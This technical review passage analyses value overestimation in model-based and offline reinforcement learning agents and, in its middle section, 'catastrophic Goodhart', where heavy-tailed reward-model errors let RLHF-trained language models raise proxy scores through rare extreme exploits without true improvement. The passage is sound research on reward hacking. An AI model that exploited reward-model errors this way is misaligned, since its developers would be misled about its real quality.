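Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with correct values inserted only at the edge-of-reach states. The agent learned the task, even though the correction affected just 0.4% of the states it encountered in training. This is strong evidence for their explanation in the simple world, where they could compute the correct values, but no real agent could apply the same correction.

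#### Why the estimates explode

Sims and colleagues also offer a proof that errors spread from the edge. If the estimate at the last state is wrong by ε, this can add an error of up to γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the estimate at step t. With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, up to 91% of the error can reach step 1. This is only an upper bound, so it does not establish that the estimates must grow. Estimates stored in a table with a separate entry for each state would not grow indefinitely, because the entries at the edge would keep their initial values.

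A neural network's value estimates can explode because raising them at trained states also raises them at neighbouring states. Suppose the estimate at the edge is always 2% above the one just inside it. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of updates then multiplies the estimates by about 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, even before adding any reward. An estimate of 100 would pass 10 billion after about 1,900 rounds.

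Penalties for model error cannot prevent this. With the true deterministic dynamics, the predicted variance and the disagreement between models are both zero, so MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become the same unpenalised algorithm. MOPO's guarantee remains formally correct, but it assumes that the agent finds the best policy for full-length runs in the model, and training on short runs breaks that assumption.

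#### Benchmark results and a remedy

Sims and colleagues repeated the comparison with three simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. An expert again scores about 100. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, the "mixed" data from its training history, and the "medium-expert" data from a partly trained policy and an expert. They propose RAVL as the remedy.

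| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
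| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics made MOBILE fail on Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper datasets. It made almost no difference on two HalfCheetah datasets, so the claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too broad. MOBILE's average score over the nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5, while RAVL's rose from 93.8 to 96.0.

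RAVL drops the penalty on model error and trains an ensemble of Q functions, usually ten, with the target

y = r + γ × (lowest of the N estimates at the next state)

The Q functions tend to agree where they had training data and disagree at edge-of-reach states, so the lowest estimate there is much lower than the average. An extra term in the training loss keeps the Q functions from becoming too similar. Sims and colleagues tuned this term's weight for each dataset, whereas MOBILE had nothing left to tune once its penalty was zero. But tuning is unlikely to explain a difference between 7 and 101.

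With learned models, both model error and the edge-of-reach problem could contribute to overestimation. Sims and colleagues found that value estimates exceeded 10 billion without any penalty. For inflated rewards to explain this at γ = 0.99, the agent would have to collect about 100 million per step. It collected between 2 and 5 per step in the model, almost exactly what it would have received in the real environment. This rules out inflated rewards as the cause, but model error could still contribute if the model predicts impossible states whose values are never updated.

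Sims and colleagues argue that penalties for model error worked by accident, because model error and edge-of-reach states both tend to occur far from the data. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q functions was moderate, at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. The case for RAVL is weaker on a benchmark where agents learn from images. Its overall score was 37.6 against 35.5 for the baseline, with standard deviations of 7.0 and 12.0, and the researchers kept a penalty on model error because it improved performance.

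Another approach is to lengthen the simulated runs. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also treats overestimation from short runs as distinct from accumulated model error, but its method continues each run as long as the model's uncertainty stays acceptable. At γ = 0.99, lengthening a run from 5 to 100 steps cuts the weight on the final value estimate from 95% to 37%, but the agent then depends more on its model.

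#### Which agents are at risk

Sims and colleagues distinguish missing states from missing actions. Recorded episodes usually continue after each step, so the next state gets its own update, but the action that the learned policy would take there may be missing. In simulated runs, the current policy supplies the actions, but the states at the end may be missing. TD-MPC2 trains its values on recorded episodes, so its main problem is missing actions. The edge-of-reach result applies more directly to agents that train on simulated runs from a fixed dataset. Online agents that train on simulated runs can visit the missing states and collect data there.

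A KL penalty reduces the edge-of-reach problem only indirectly. If the policy closely imitates the recorded behaviour, its simulated runs tend to end in or near recorded states, where values receive updates. This protection weakens as the policy departs from that behaviour to earn more reward.

### Errors with heavy tails

Staying close to the data may not limit the harm if a few errors are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied this problem in language models trained on human feedback in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers train these models to score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements, and usually add a KL penalty for departing from the original language model. The score is a proxy for an output's true utility, and the error is the difference between the two.

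A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases, meaning that exp(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. For example, a distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues says that if scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales down the rest. The average rises by about c or more, since an event with probability c/t now contributes at least t. The KL divergence is at most about

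(c/t) log(1/P(X > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as the threshold rises. With c = 10, as in the table, the average score rises by about 15 with the 1/x³ tail and by about 10 with an exponential tail.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t | KL with a 1/x³ tail | KL with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
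| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Another theorem extends the result to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text. If true utility has light tails, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero cannot gain much utility over it. Such a policy can therefore achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no true improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

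The policies in this construction do little harm relative to the reference. In the last row of the table, only one output in 100,000 changes, so if true utility ranges from 0 to 100, its average can fall by at most 0.001 points. But estimated improvement no longer implies real improvement, so the agent may miss out on any real gain.

The theorem also proves only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a fixed penalty would more often increase both the score and the KL divergence, and possibly true utility as well. They are more concerned about training that holds the KL divergence at a set level. They argue informally that a model trained this way could raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and that the quality of its other answers might decline.

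#### When regularisation works

Regularisation works well if the error is independent of true utility and both have light tails. The regularised policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(utility/β) × exp(error/β). When the error is independent of utility, the second factor does not change the distribution of utility, so the policy achieves the same true utility as one that maximises utility directly with the same β.

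Suppose that under the reference policy, utility and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 3. At β = 0.5, average utility rises to 2 and average error to 18. The proxy then overestimates the policy's average utility by 18, yet the policy is better than the reference and the errors have not reduced its utility.

Kwa and colleagues state in their fourth theorem that, when utility has no upper limit, average true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. The last step of the published proof is circular because it assumes this growth. Splitting the exponential as above gives a valid proof if the tails are light enough for the exponential averages to stay finite.

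Light-tailed error alone is not enough for the guarantee to hold. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but it has a variance of 4 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is always zero otherwise. If an agent accepts only outputs with very high proxy scores, nearly all of them are mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, average utility approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the noisy outputs, those with utility near 1 need the smallest errors to qualify. With either limit, more selection eventually stops improving the result. If the noisy outputs had utilities between −3 and −1 instead, the limit would be −1, which is worse than the reference average of 0.

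Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts generated by a language model, and most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 while raising the average score by only about 0.02. Because these tests measured the total score, they are only indirect evidence that the error is light-tailed.

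#### From reward errors to value errors

The first theorem uses only the distribution of a score under the reference policy, so it also applies when the score is an estimated value Q(s, a) and the action's true value replaces utility. If value errors have a heavy tail, a policy can have a much higher estimated value than the reference policy while hardly differing from it. The measurements of reward models do not show whether value errors have such tails.

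An online agent can correct a value error by trying the action, but a policy that takes the action once in 100,000 decisions will seldom do so. Meanwhile, bootstrapping can spread the error to earlier states, because their targets include the average estimate under the policy. The 15 points of inflation in the table would pass to those states even though the policy had barely changed. Since each target usually samples a single action, the inflation would come from an occasional enormous target.

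The heavy-tail construction requires unbounded values, which no computer can store. Kwa and colleagues note that a finite set of inputs cannot produce a heavy tail in the strict sense, and that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. TD-MPC2's value function is also bounded. It uses 101 levels between −10 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, which allows estimates up to about 22,000. A designer who knows that returns lie between 0 and 100 can clip the estimates to that range. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 can then raise its average estimate by at most about 1.2 points, so the construction no longer works.

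Even with clipped estimates, losses can be large unless the KL divergence is tiny. Suppose the reference policy takes one action once in a million decisions. That action is worth 0 but is estimated at 100, the maximum, while all other actions are correctly estimated to be worth 50. At β = 5 the regularised policy loses 1.1 points, but at β = 2 it takes the bad action almost every time and loses nearly 50. For any errors between −100 and 100, the sub-Gaussian bound caps the loss from a single decision at 5,000/β, which is vacuous unless β is above 50.

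Clipping can also remove real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are themselves heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

A different penalty can rule out the construction without clipping. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1, defined as

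log E_μ[(π/μ)^α] / (α − 1)

Raising the probability ratio to a power makes the divergence large when a very rare event becomes much more likely, even if it stays rare. For the 1/x³ tail at α = 2, the divergence rises from 11.5 in the first row of the table to 18.4 in the last, while the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence prevents unlimited inflation of the score if the tail is sub-Weibull, meaning that it falls at least as fast as exp(−xᵇ) for some b > 0, up to scale. This condition covers some heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/x³. A limit at α = 2 still works for that tail because its variance is finite. The result limits how far the score can rise, but it does not guarantee that true utility rises too.

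### A search that fails with perfect values

An agent can lose reward even if its value estimates contain no errors. Chang and colleagues showed this with a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action traps it in a dead end. Only the last state of the chain gives a reward. The agent knows the exact dynamics and the exact value of every state. It plans by drawing m random sequences of n actions, simulating them and choosing the one with the highest score.

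A sequence scores above zero only if every action in it is the correct one. With A possible actions, the chance that the search finds at least one such sequence is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the results are as follows.

| Horizon n | Chance of finding a sequence with value |
|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 1 |
| 2 | 0.99996 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 |

Restoring the 63% chance at a horizon of 10 would take 10 billion samples. Even at a horizon of 3, the risk of failure compounds because the agent has to plan again at every step. When the search fails, all its sequences score zero, and the agent picks the correct first action about 10% of the time. Its chance of moving forward is therefore about 67% at each step, and its chance of doing so ten times in a row on a long chain is about 2%. An agent that always moved to the next state with the highest value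 would make no mistakes.

This case breaks the assumption that the planner finds a nearly optimal plan. The value and model terms in LOOP's bound are zero, so the planner's shortfall, εₚ, accounts for the whole loss. Neither limiting value error nor being pessimistic about values can reduce this loss. It does not count as harm because no wrong value causes it.

A longer horizon also makes the search in the chain less likely to succeed, which is easy to miss in the bounds. Lengthening the horizon from 3 to 10 reduces the coefficient on value error in LOOP's bound from about 65 to 19, but it reduces the chance of a successful search in the chain from 63% to one in ten million.

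A learned policy guides TD-MPC2's search by supplying 24 of the 512 candidates. With perfect values, that policy would propose the correct action at every step of the chain. TD-MPC2 also refines its candidates over several rounds, but this helps only if some score better than others. Candidates can differ in score in many robot tasks because those tasks reward partial success, whereas the chain rewards only a perfect sequence. Policy-guided search still becomes harder as the horizon grows, particularly when the policy is imperfect or the task requires a precise sequence of actions.

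Regularisation can make the learned policy less helpful. Suppose the recorded behaviour takes the correct action 10% of the time, as random choice would, and that this action is worth 50 and the others 0. At β = 10, the regularised policy takes the correct action 94% of the time, so its 24 proposals almost certainly include a successful three-step sequence. At β = 50, it takes the correct action only 23% of the time, and the chance that any of its proposals succeeds is 26%. The value estimates are perfect in both cases, but a strong penalty makes the learned policy imitate a planner that usually fails.

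## Measurements of value error in trained agents

The constructed cases show that an overestimate can persist and mislead a planner, but not how large such errors become in practice. A few studies have measured them in agents that train without any penalty for deviating from the planner's behaviour. To estimate the true value, researchers run a policy many times in the simulator and average its discounted returns. The result depends on which policy they run and which states they start from.

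### Errors at the start of an episode

Lin and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on four tasks and averaged its value estimates at the starting states of episodes. They compared this average with the discounted return of 100 episodes in which the learned policy acted without the planner. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Components in each action | Overestimate | Estimate ÷ true value |
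|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% | 1.2 |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% | 3.3 |
| Humanoid slide | 61 | 746% | 8.5 |
| Humanoid run | 61 | 2,159% | 22.6 |

The error was large in all three high-dimensional tasks and did not shrink towards zero during training. Lin and colleagues observed that overestimation worsens as tasks become more complex, particularly when actions have many components, and attributed this to policy mismatch. But there were only four tasks, and they differ in many ways besides dimension. For example, the error in one humanoid task is nearly three times that in the other, although both use the same robot.

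### One planning step or three

Lin and colleagues also trained TD-MPC2 on the humanoid run task with horizons of 1 and 3 and tracked the value error for 2 million steps. Both agents heavily overestimated values. With a horizon of 1, the error grew almost linearly throughout. With a horizon of 3, it grew faster at first and then slowed, and this agent ended with a higher return.

They presented the result as further support for their theory. They argued that the error starts lower at horizon 1 because the planner and the greedy policy perform more alike early in training, and that it later grows faster because, under Theorem 4.1, short horizons amplify errors more. The theorem's multipliers are indeed about three times as large at horizon 1. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 199 instead of 66 for the previous performance gap, and 39,600 instead of 13,200 for the previous value error.

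However, the theorem bounds the gap in return between the planner and the learned policy, while the experiment tracked value error. Value error is only an input to the theorem, which doesn't predict how that error grows. The multipliers are also larger at horizon 1 from the first round, which would suggest faster growth from the start, but the opposite happened. Lin and colleagues needed a second argument for the early phase, and the two arguments together could have explained either order.

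The curves do show that 2 million steps of new data did not remove the overestimates in this task, and that at horizon 1 they were still growing. Policy mismatch could explain the early difference, because a planner that plans three steps ahead can depart further from the learned policy than one that plans one step ahead. It does not obviously explain why the error kept growing at horizon 1, where the mismatch should be smallest. The horizon also sets how many steps the training loss covers, so the two agents may have differed in how they learned their models as well as in how they planned.

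### Errors against the policy that acts

Chang and colleagues tested whether the estimates are also too high for the policy that controls the robot. They trained ten agents per task for a million steps each, then recorded 50 state-action pairs from each agent, spaced 20 time steps apart. For each pair, they reset the simulator to the recorded state, took the recorded action, and let the agent continue to the end of the episode, repeating this 100 times.

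The main experiment added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q without changing MR.Q's value targets. This introduced overestimation in nearly every environment, even though those targets use the lower of two value estimates.

Return fell in 16 of the 17 tasks in this comparison. The average dropped from 6,039 to 169 on Walker2d and from 868 to 111 on a task in which a humanoid has to stand. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where overestimation was lowest. Its return rose from 6,901 to 7,068, but the 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the planner may have made no difference there.

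Adding the planner sometimes raised returns. Chang and colleagues also ran both versions on HumanoidBench, which includes Lin and colleagues' two humanoid tasks. For the robot with hands, the planner raised the average return from 308 to 381 and the return on the run task from 44 to 272. For the robot without hands, the average fell from 476 to 464. The published value errors don't cover these tasks, so it is unknown whether the planner helped the robot with hands despite overestimation or because there was little of it.

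### Model accuracy and the benefit of planning

Chang and colleagues measured two errors in MR.Q and TD-MPC2 to test whether inaccurate models explain why planning fails. The dynamics error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual latent states over the three planning steps. The unroll error is the absolute difference between the score a planner would compute (three predicted rewards plus a value estimate) and the true return. They changed the last layer of MR.Q's encoder to match TD-MPC2's so that the two agents' dynamics errors would be on a similar scale.

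In the table, dynamics errors are in units of 0.00001, and "change" is the return with a planner minus the return without one. The first twelve tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum return per episode is 1,000. The last five come from Gym, where returns can reach many thousands.

| Task | MR.Q dynamics | MR.Q unroll | MR.Q change | TD-MPC2 dynamics | TD-MPC2 unroll | TD-MPC2 change |
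|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 0.04 | 3.0 | −107 | 0.14 | 7.2 | +121 |
| Cheetah run | 3.2 | 2.3 | −174 | 4.9 | 3.4 | +40 |
| Dog stand | 8.6 | 15.5 | −238 | 4.4 | 3.7 | −349 |
| Dog walk | 7.4 | 11.1 | −261 | 10.0 | 2.7 | +3 |
| Dog trot | 2.6 | 3.3 | −207 | 8.2 | 69.3 | +80 |
| Dog run | 3.5 | 1.1 | −208 | 12.5 | 5.3 | +23 |
| Hopper stand | 2.5 | 3.1 | −28 | 21.2 | 33.9 | +236 |
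| Hopper hop | 3.8 | 14.1 | −27 | 16.1 | 6.7 | +202 |
| Humanoid stand | 5.3 | 4.0 | −757 | 3.4 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Humanoid walk | 12.2 | 14.9 | −291 | 8.8 | 40.6 | +273 |
| Humanoid run | 4.2 | 1.9 | −96 | 9.3 | 9.8 | +67 |
| Walker run | 3.0 | 12.5 | −263 | 4.4 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Gym Ant | 4.8 | 137 | +166 | 11.5 | 539 | −1,901 |
| Gym HalfCheetah | 5.4 | 208 | −8,395 | 15.9 | 59.7 | +6,502 |
| Gym Hopper | 3.6 | 12.8 | −1,990 | 1.5 | 212 | −784 |
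| Gym Humanoid | 5.2 | 809 | −5,693 | 24.4 | 305 | −351 |
| Gym Walker2d | 2.5 | 36.6 | −5,870 | 3.3 | 43.6 | −1,963 |

MR.Q has lower dynamics error than TD-MPC2 in 13 tasks and lower unroll error in 11, yet planning helps MR.Q in only one task and TD-MPC2 in 12. Within TD-MPC2, the errors also don't distinguish the tasks where planning helps from those where it doesn't. Its second-lowest dynamics error is on Gym Hopper, where the planner reduced its return, and its second-highest is on Hopper stand, where the planner added 236 points.

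This is good evidence that average model accuracy does not predict whether planning helps. Model error may still be part of the problem, because both errors were measured along the agent's own trajectories. A planner compares hundreds of candidate sequences and favours those that its model and value function overrate, so it can exploit errors that barely affect an average over visited states.

The unroll error also includes the value estimate, so the table is evidence against the simple claim that inaccurate values make planning fail. On the Humanoid stand task, TD-MPC2's unroll error is ten times MR.Q's, yet planning helps TD-MPC2 and greatly harms MR.Q. One possible reason is that the unroll error treats a score 10 points too low the same as one 10 points too high, although only the second makes the planner more likely to choose the plan being scored. The table also gives only one set of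 errors for MR.Q, so it cannot show whether adding the planner changed them.

#### Where planning harms TD-MPC2

The planner reduced TD-MPC2's return on Dog stand, Ant, Gym Hopper, Gym Humanoid and Walker2d. Given the final returns that Chang and colleagues list, these reductions amount to losses of 44% to 75%. TD-MPC2 overestimated values less overall than MR.Q with a planner, but its overestimates remained high in these five tasks.

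In four of the five Gym tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or leaves its normal posture. The exception is HalfCheetah, where the planner added 6,502 points. An agent that predicts these endings badly would overestimate its future reward and choose poor plans, so the endings could cause both the overestimation and the loss of points. They cannot explain MR.Q's results, because adding a planner lowered its score on HalfCheetah by 8,395 points.

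### How the choice of measurement changes the error

Lin and colleagues' percentages depend heavily on their decision to measure against the learned policy. *Dream-MPC* lists returns for trained TD-MPC2 agents with the planner switched on and with it switched off only at test time. On the humanoid run task the agents earned 136 with the planner and 8 without it, and on the slide task 237 and 14. An estimate that matched the planner's return exactly would therefore be about 1,600% too high for the learned policy in both tasks. This is as large as the errors that Lin and colleagues found, so their figures alone do not establish that the estimates were too high for the planner. (The comparison is rough, because these returns are undiscounted and the runs varied widely.)

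Measuring value error against the planner's return creates a different problem, because correct values look inflated when the planner searches badly. In the chain of states from Chang and colleagues' counterexample, a planner with perfect values and a horizon of 3 has about a 2% chance of getting through ten steps. The value function correctly gives the return of an agent that always moves forward, which is roughly fifty times what the planner earns. By this measure, the gap is overestimation, although the search causes all of it.

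Percentage errors can be misleading because they are divided by the true return. Suppose one policy is worth 80 and has an estimate of 92, while another is worth 1 and has an estimate of 22.6. The errors are 12 and 21.6 points, but as percentages they are 15% and 2,160%. A moderate error is therefore a huge percentage when the policy is poor. The percentage also rises whenever the true return falls and the estimate stays the same.

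The measured error also depends on which states are sampled. Lin and colleagues chose initial states partly because errors passed back through the targets accumulate there, which makes overestimation easier to see. Their figures are therefore probably higher than an average over a whole episode. Chang and colleagues sampled along the trajectory, which is closer to the range of states where the agent makes decisions. Neither study measured errors at the end states of plans that the planner rejected, although the value estimates there also determine which plan it chooses.

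### An agent that underestimates

*Dream-MPC* repeated Lin and colleagues' measurement on Dog Run and got a different result. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training, by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and underestimated them by the end. The paper concludes that the mechanism may be more complex than a systematic upward bias. The measurement covers one task and three training runs, but it shows that TD-MPC2's value estimates are not always too high after training.

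When the researchers trained TD-MPC2 without its planner, it had small value errors on its own policy but earned less reward. An agent can therefore have small value errors and still perform poorly, because it can accurately predict a bad policy's low return.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, value functions trained with and without a planner both underestimated the returns of a stronger agent, BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy imitates the planner. The value function trained without a planner gave nearly the same low value to every BMPC episode, while the one trained with a planner was fairly accurate for the episodes with lower returns.

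Part of this underestimation may not be error, because a Q function trained for a weak policy estimates the return if that policy takes over after the current action. On Dog Run, TD-MPC2's learned policy earned 89 and BMPC's earned 670, so a perfect estimate of the first policy's return would be 87% too low for the second. The experiment helps show whether a value function can assign high values to good behaviour, but it does not measure how accurately the function estimates the return of its own policy.

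### From value error to lost reward

Chang and colleagues describe a clear relationship between overestimation and the change in return from planning. But the two quantities are not independent, because both depend on the return of the acting policy. A planner that performs badly for a reason unrelated to overestimation lowers both the return and the true value against which they measure overestimation.

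*Dream-MPC* reports that, among episodes of trained BMPC agents on Dog Run, those with higher absolute value errors tended to have lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the policy acted alone and −0.66 with the sampling planner. The errors are calculated from the returns, though, so if the agent's estimates were similar in every episode and close to its best returns, the worst episodes would automatically have the largest errors. Disagreement among BMPC's five Q functions is calculated without the return, so it avoids this problem. It correlated with return even more strongly, at −0.93 with the policy alone and −0.88 with the planner. But a robot that stumbles reaches unfamiliar states in which the Q functions disagree, so the stumble may cause the disagreement.

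The MR.Q experiment is stronger evidence because it deliberately changed the acting policy and kept the value-learning method the same. Using the planner to act lowered return in most of the 17 tasks and raised the measured overestimation, but the experiment does not establish that the overestimation caused the lower return. The planner also changed the training data, and the measurement compared the value estimates with the planner's return instead of the learned policy's. Chang and colleagues tested the cause more directly in their own method, MRS.Q, by lowering the estimates while keeping the planner.

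Estimating the harm per unit of value error requires replacing the wrong estimates with correct ones, leaving the model and the planner unchanged, and measuring how much the return rises. Sims and colleagues did something close to this in their simple world, where they could compute the correct values. Nobody has reported such an experiment for TD-MPC2 or MR.Q, so a 200% overestimate could eliminate most of one agent's return without affecting another's, depending on whether it changes the order in which the planner ranks its candidates.

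The measurements don't test the theoretical limits either. On a scale where returns cannot exceed 100, the bound of 194ε on the planner's loss relative to the learned policy rules nothing out once ε, the largest value error at any state, passes 0.52. Even the 15% error on Hopper-Stand exceeds 0.52 if the learned policy is worth more than 3.5 points, so no result from that agent could contradict the bound. The cap for regularised policies sets no limit on these agents because they have β = 0. Testing it on a regularised agent would require the spread of the value errors over the reference policy's actions, but Lin and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both reported averages.

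## Trials of policy regularisation in planning agents

TD-MPC2, which produced the large overestimates, has no penalty on its learned policy. Several groups have since added a penalty, or something close to one, and trained the resulting agents on simulated robots. These agents usually achieved higher returns than TD-MPC2, sometimes several times higher. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from smaller value errors, and none of the algorithms exactly matches the one in the proofs.

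### A penalty built from stored plans

Lin and colleagues changed fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2's code. Their agent, TD-M(PC)², works as follows.

1. The planner searches as before and ends with a bell-shaped distribution over the next action. The agent draws an action from it and executes it.
2. The agent stores that distribution in the replay buffer, together with the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
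3. The world model and the Q function learn exactly as in TD-MPC2, so the value target still uses an action from the learned policy.
4. The policy learns by minimising the loss

L = −E_π[Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)]

where μ is the stored distribution. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.0001 and β to 1 for every task.

When μ is a normal distribution, log μ falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so a deviation of d in one component of the action is penalised by βd²/(2σ²), where σ is the planner's standard deviation. With β = 1 and σ at its minimum of 0.05, the penalty for a deviation of 0.1 is 2 points, or 122 points if all 61 components of a humanoid's action deviate that much. The penalty is therefore very strong where σ is small and weak where it is large.

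Lin and colleagues found that applying the penalty from the start sometimes trapped the agent in behaviour that earned little reward. So they set β to zero until a running measure of the Q estimates exceeded 2. On the Control Suite's humanoid run task, this left the policy unconstrained for about the first 100,000 of 2 million steps. On most tasks with more frequent rewards, the delay made little difference.

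The agent was tested on 21 tasks. Fourteen came from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid with hands has 61 action components, and seven used the dog and humanoid robots of the DeepMind Control Suite. On HumanoidBench, with five runs per task, the agent's average return at the end of training was more than double TD-MPC2's. This average excludes a reaching task with a different reward scale. Returns improved most on the run, slide and pole tasks. On the Control Suite, with three runs per task, the agent's average was only slightly higher than TD-MPC2's. Returns improved clearly on three dog tasks and stayed about the same on the humanoid tasks.

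The HumanoidBench team supplied the TD-MPC2 scores on its benchmark, so differences in code or settings could have contributed to the gap. These differences are unlikely to explain all of the gap, because Serra-Gomez and colleagues later trained TD-MPC2 themselves and also obtained low scores on many of these tasks.

#### What happened to the value error

Lin and colleagues repeated their measurement of value error on the same four tasks as before. In all four, the estimates at the start of an episode were much closer to the learned policy's actual returns, as their explanation predicts. However, the error can shrink either because the estimate falls or because the policy's returns rise. Suppose the estimate is 60, the unregularised policy has a return of 10 and the regularised one has a return of 50. The overestimate then falls from 50 points to 10 although the estimate has not changed.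 Since the penalty pulls the learned policy towards a planner that performs better, part of the reduction in error probably comes from higher returns.

Results from a variant based on AWAC show why value error and reward need to be measured separately. AWAC is an offline method that imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. Lin and colleagues reported that the variant could reduce overestimation on high-dimensional tasks, but that it performed worse than their penalty and could make training unstable.

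### When imitation does nearly as well

Lin and colleagues also compared three strengths of regularisation on two tasks, dog trot and humanoid run. One agent used β = 0.05 and another used the usual β = 1. The third dropped Q from the policy loss and only imitated the planner. All three performed about equally well. Lin and colleagues concluded that the strength of the penalty has a limited effect and that conservatism is the dominant factor in high-dimensional tasks.

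The agent still relies on a value function, because the planner scores its candidates with Q and the network then copies the planner's choice. The policy improves through the search, which already uses the values. Training the network to maximise Q directly seems to add little, at least on these two tasks.

Imitation also changes which errors affect training. In the example with A and B, the planner correctly takes A, which is worth 20, while Q overestimates B at 30. A network that imitates the planner proposes A, so the target for the previous state is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8, which is correct. The estimate for B is still wrong, but no target uses it. If the planner chooses an action whose value is overestimated, the network copies the mistake, but the agent has also executed the action and recorded the result.

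The similar scores at β = 0.05 and β = 1 are surprising because the single-decision cap is 20 times larger at β = 0.05. One reason may be that 0.05 is not weak for a robot with 61 action components. A deviation of 0.1 in each component still incurs a penalty of 6.1 points when the planner's standard deviation is at its minimum. Or little harmful error may have remained at either setting. Lin and colleagues tested no value between 0 and 0.05, so the ablation does not show how much regularisation is enough.

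### Imitating a refreshed planner

In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the policy network solely by imitating the planner. They developed their agent, BMPC, after observing a problem in TD-MPC2. Its network performed about as well as its planner on an easy walking robot task, but fell far behind on the Control Suite's humanoid run and dog run tasks, where the planner's estimated improvement over the network's proposals kept growing. Because the value function describes the network's behaviour, a weak network leaves the planner relying on the values of a weak policy.

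BMPC's network minimises its KL divergence from the planner's distribution, with a small bonus for randomness. Because the size of this divergence varies greatly between tasks, the agent divides it by a running measure of its spread.

BMPC also learns a state value V(s) instead of Q(s, a). For each target, the world model simulates one step from a recorded state using the network's current action, and the agent adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state. The target depends on the model's prediction for that action, whereas TD-MPC2's target depends on a Q estimate. Like the Q estimate, the model's prediction may be wrong if the buffer lacks the action. Wang and colleagues simulated only one step because the model's errors build up over longer simulations.

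Plans in the buffer go out of date as the agent improves. Re-planning every sampled state at every update would take too much computation, so BMPC re-plans 20 sequences from a batch of 256 at every tenth update and writes the new distributions to the buffer. On average, it re-plans 0.8% of the samples, compared with about 99% in earlier methods of this type. This re-planning adds 10% to 20% to training time.

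Refreshing can pass value errors on to the network. An original stored distribution produced an action whose outcome is in the buffer. A refreshed distribution may favour an action that the agent has never tried in that state, perhaps because the value function overrates it, and the network still imitates it. Such targets may be common, since with one update per environment step, a million steps would refresh 2 million sequences, or two for every entry in a full buffer. Fresher plans also make the reference policy less like the behaviour that produced the data.

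Wang and colleagues reported better sample efficiency than earlier methods across 42 tasks from the Control Suite and HumanoidBench, with the clearest gains in high-dimensional locomotion. Their results support training the network by imitation, but BMPC also changes the value targets, so its lead over TD-MPC2 does not measure the effect of imitation alone.

### Weighting imitation by value

BOOM, which Zhan and colleagues introduced in *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (2025), keeps TD-MPC2's training of the policy to maximise Q and adds an imitation term. As Serra-Gomez and colleagues present it, the added term maximises

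Σ w(s, a) log π(a|s), with w(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q/τ)

over recorded states and actions, where the temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour high values. With τ = 10, an action with an estimate of 30 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with an estimate of 20.

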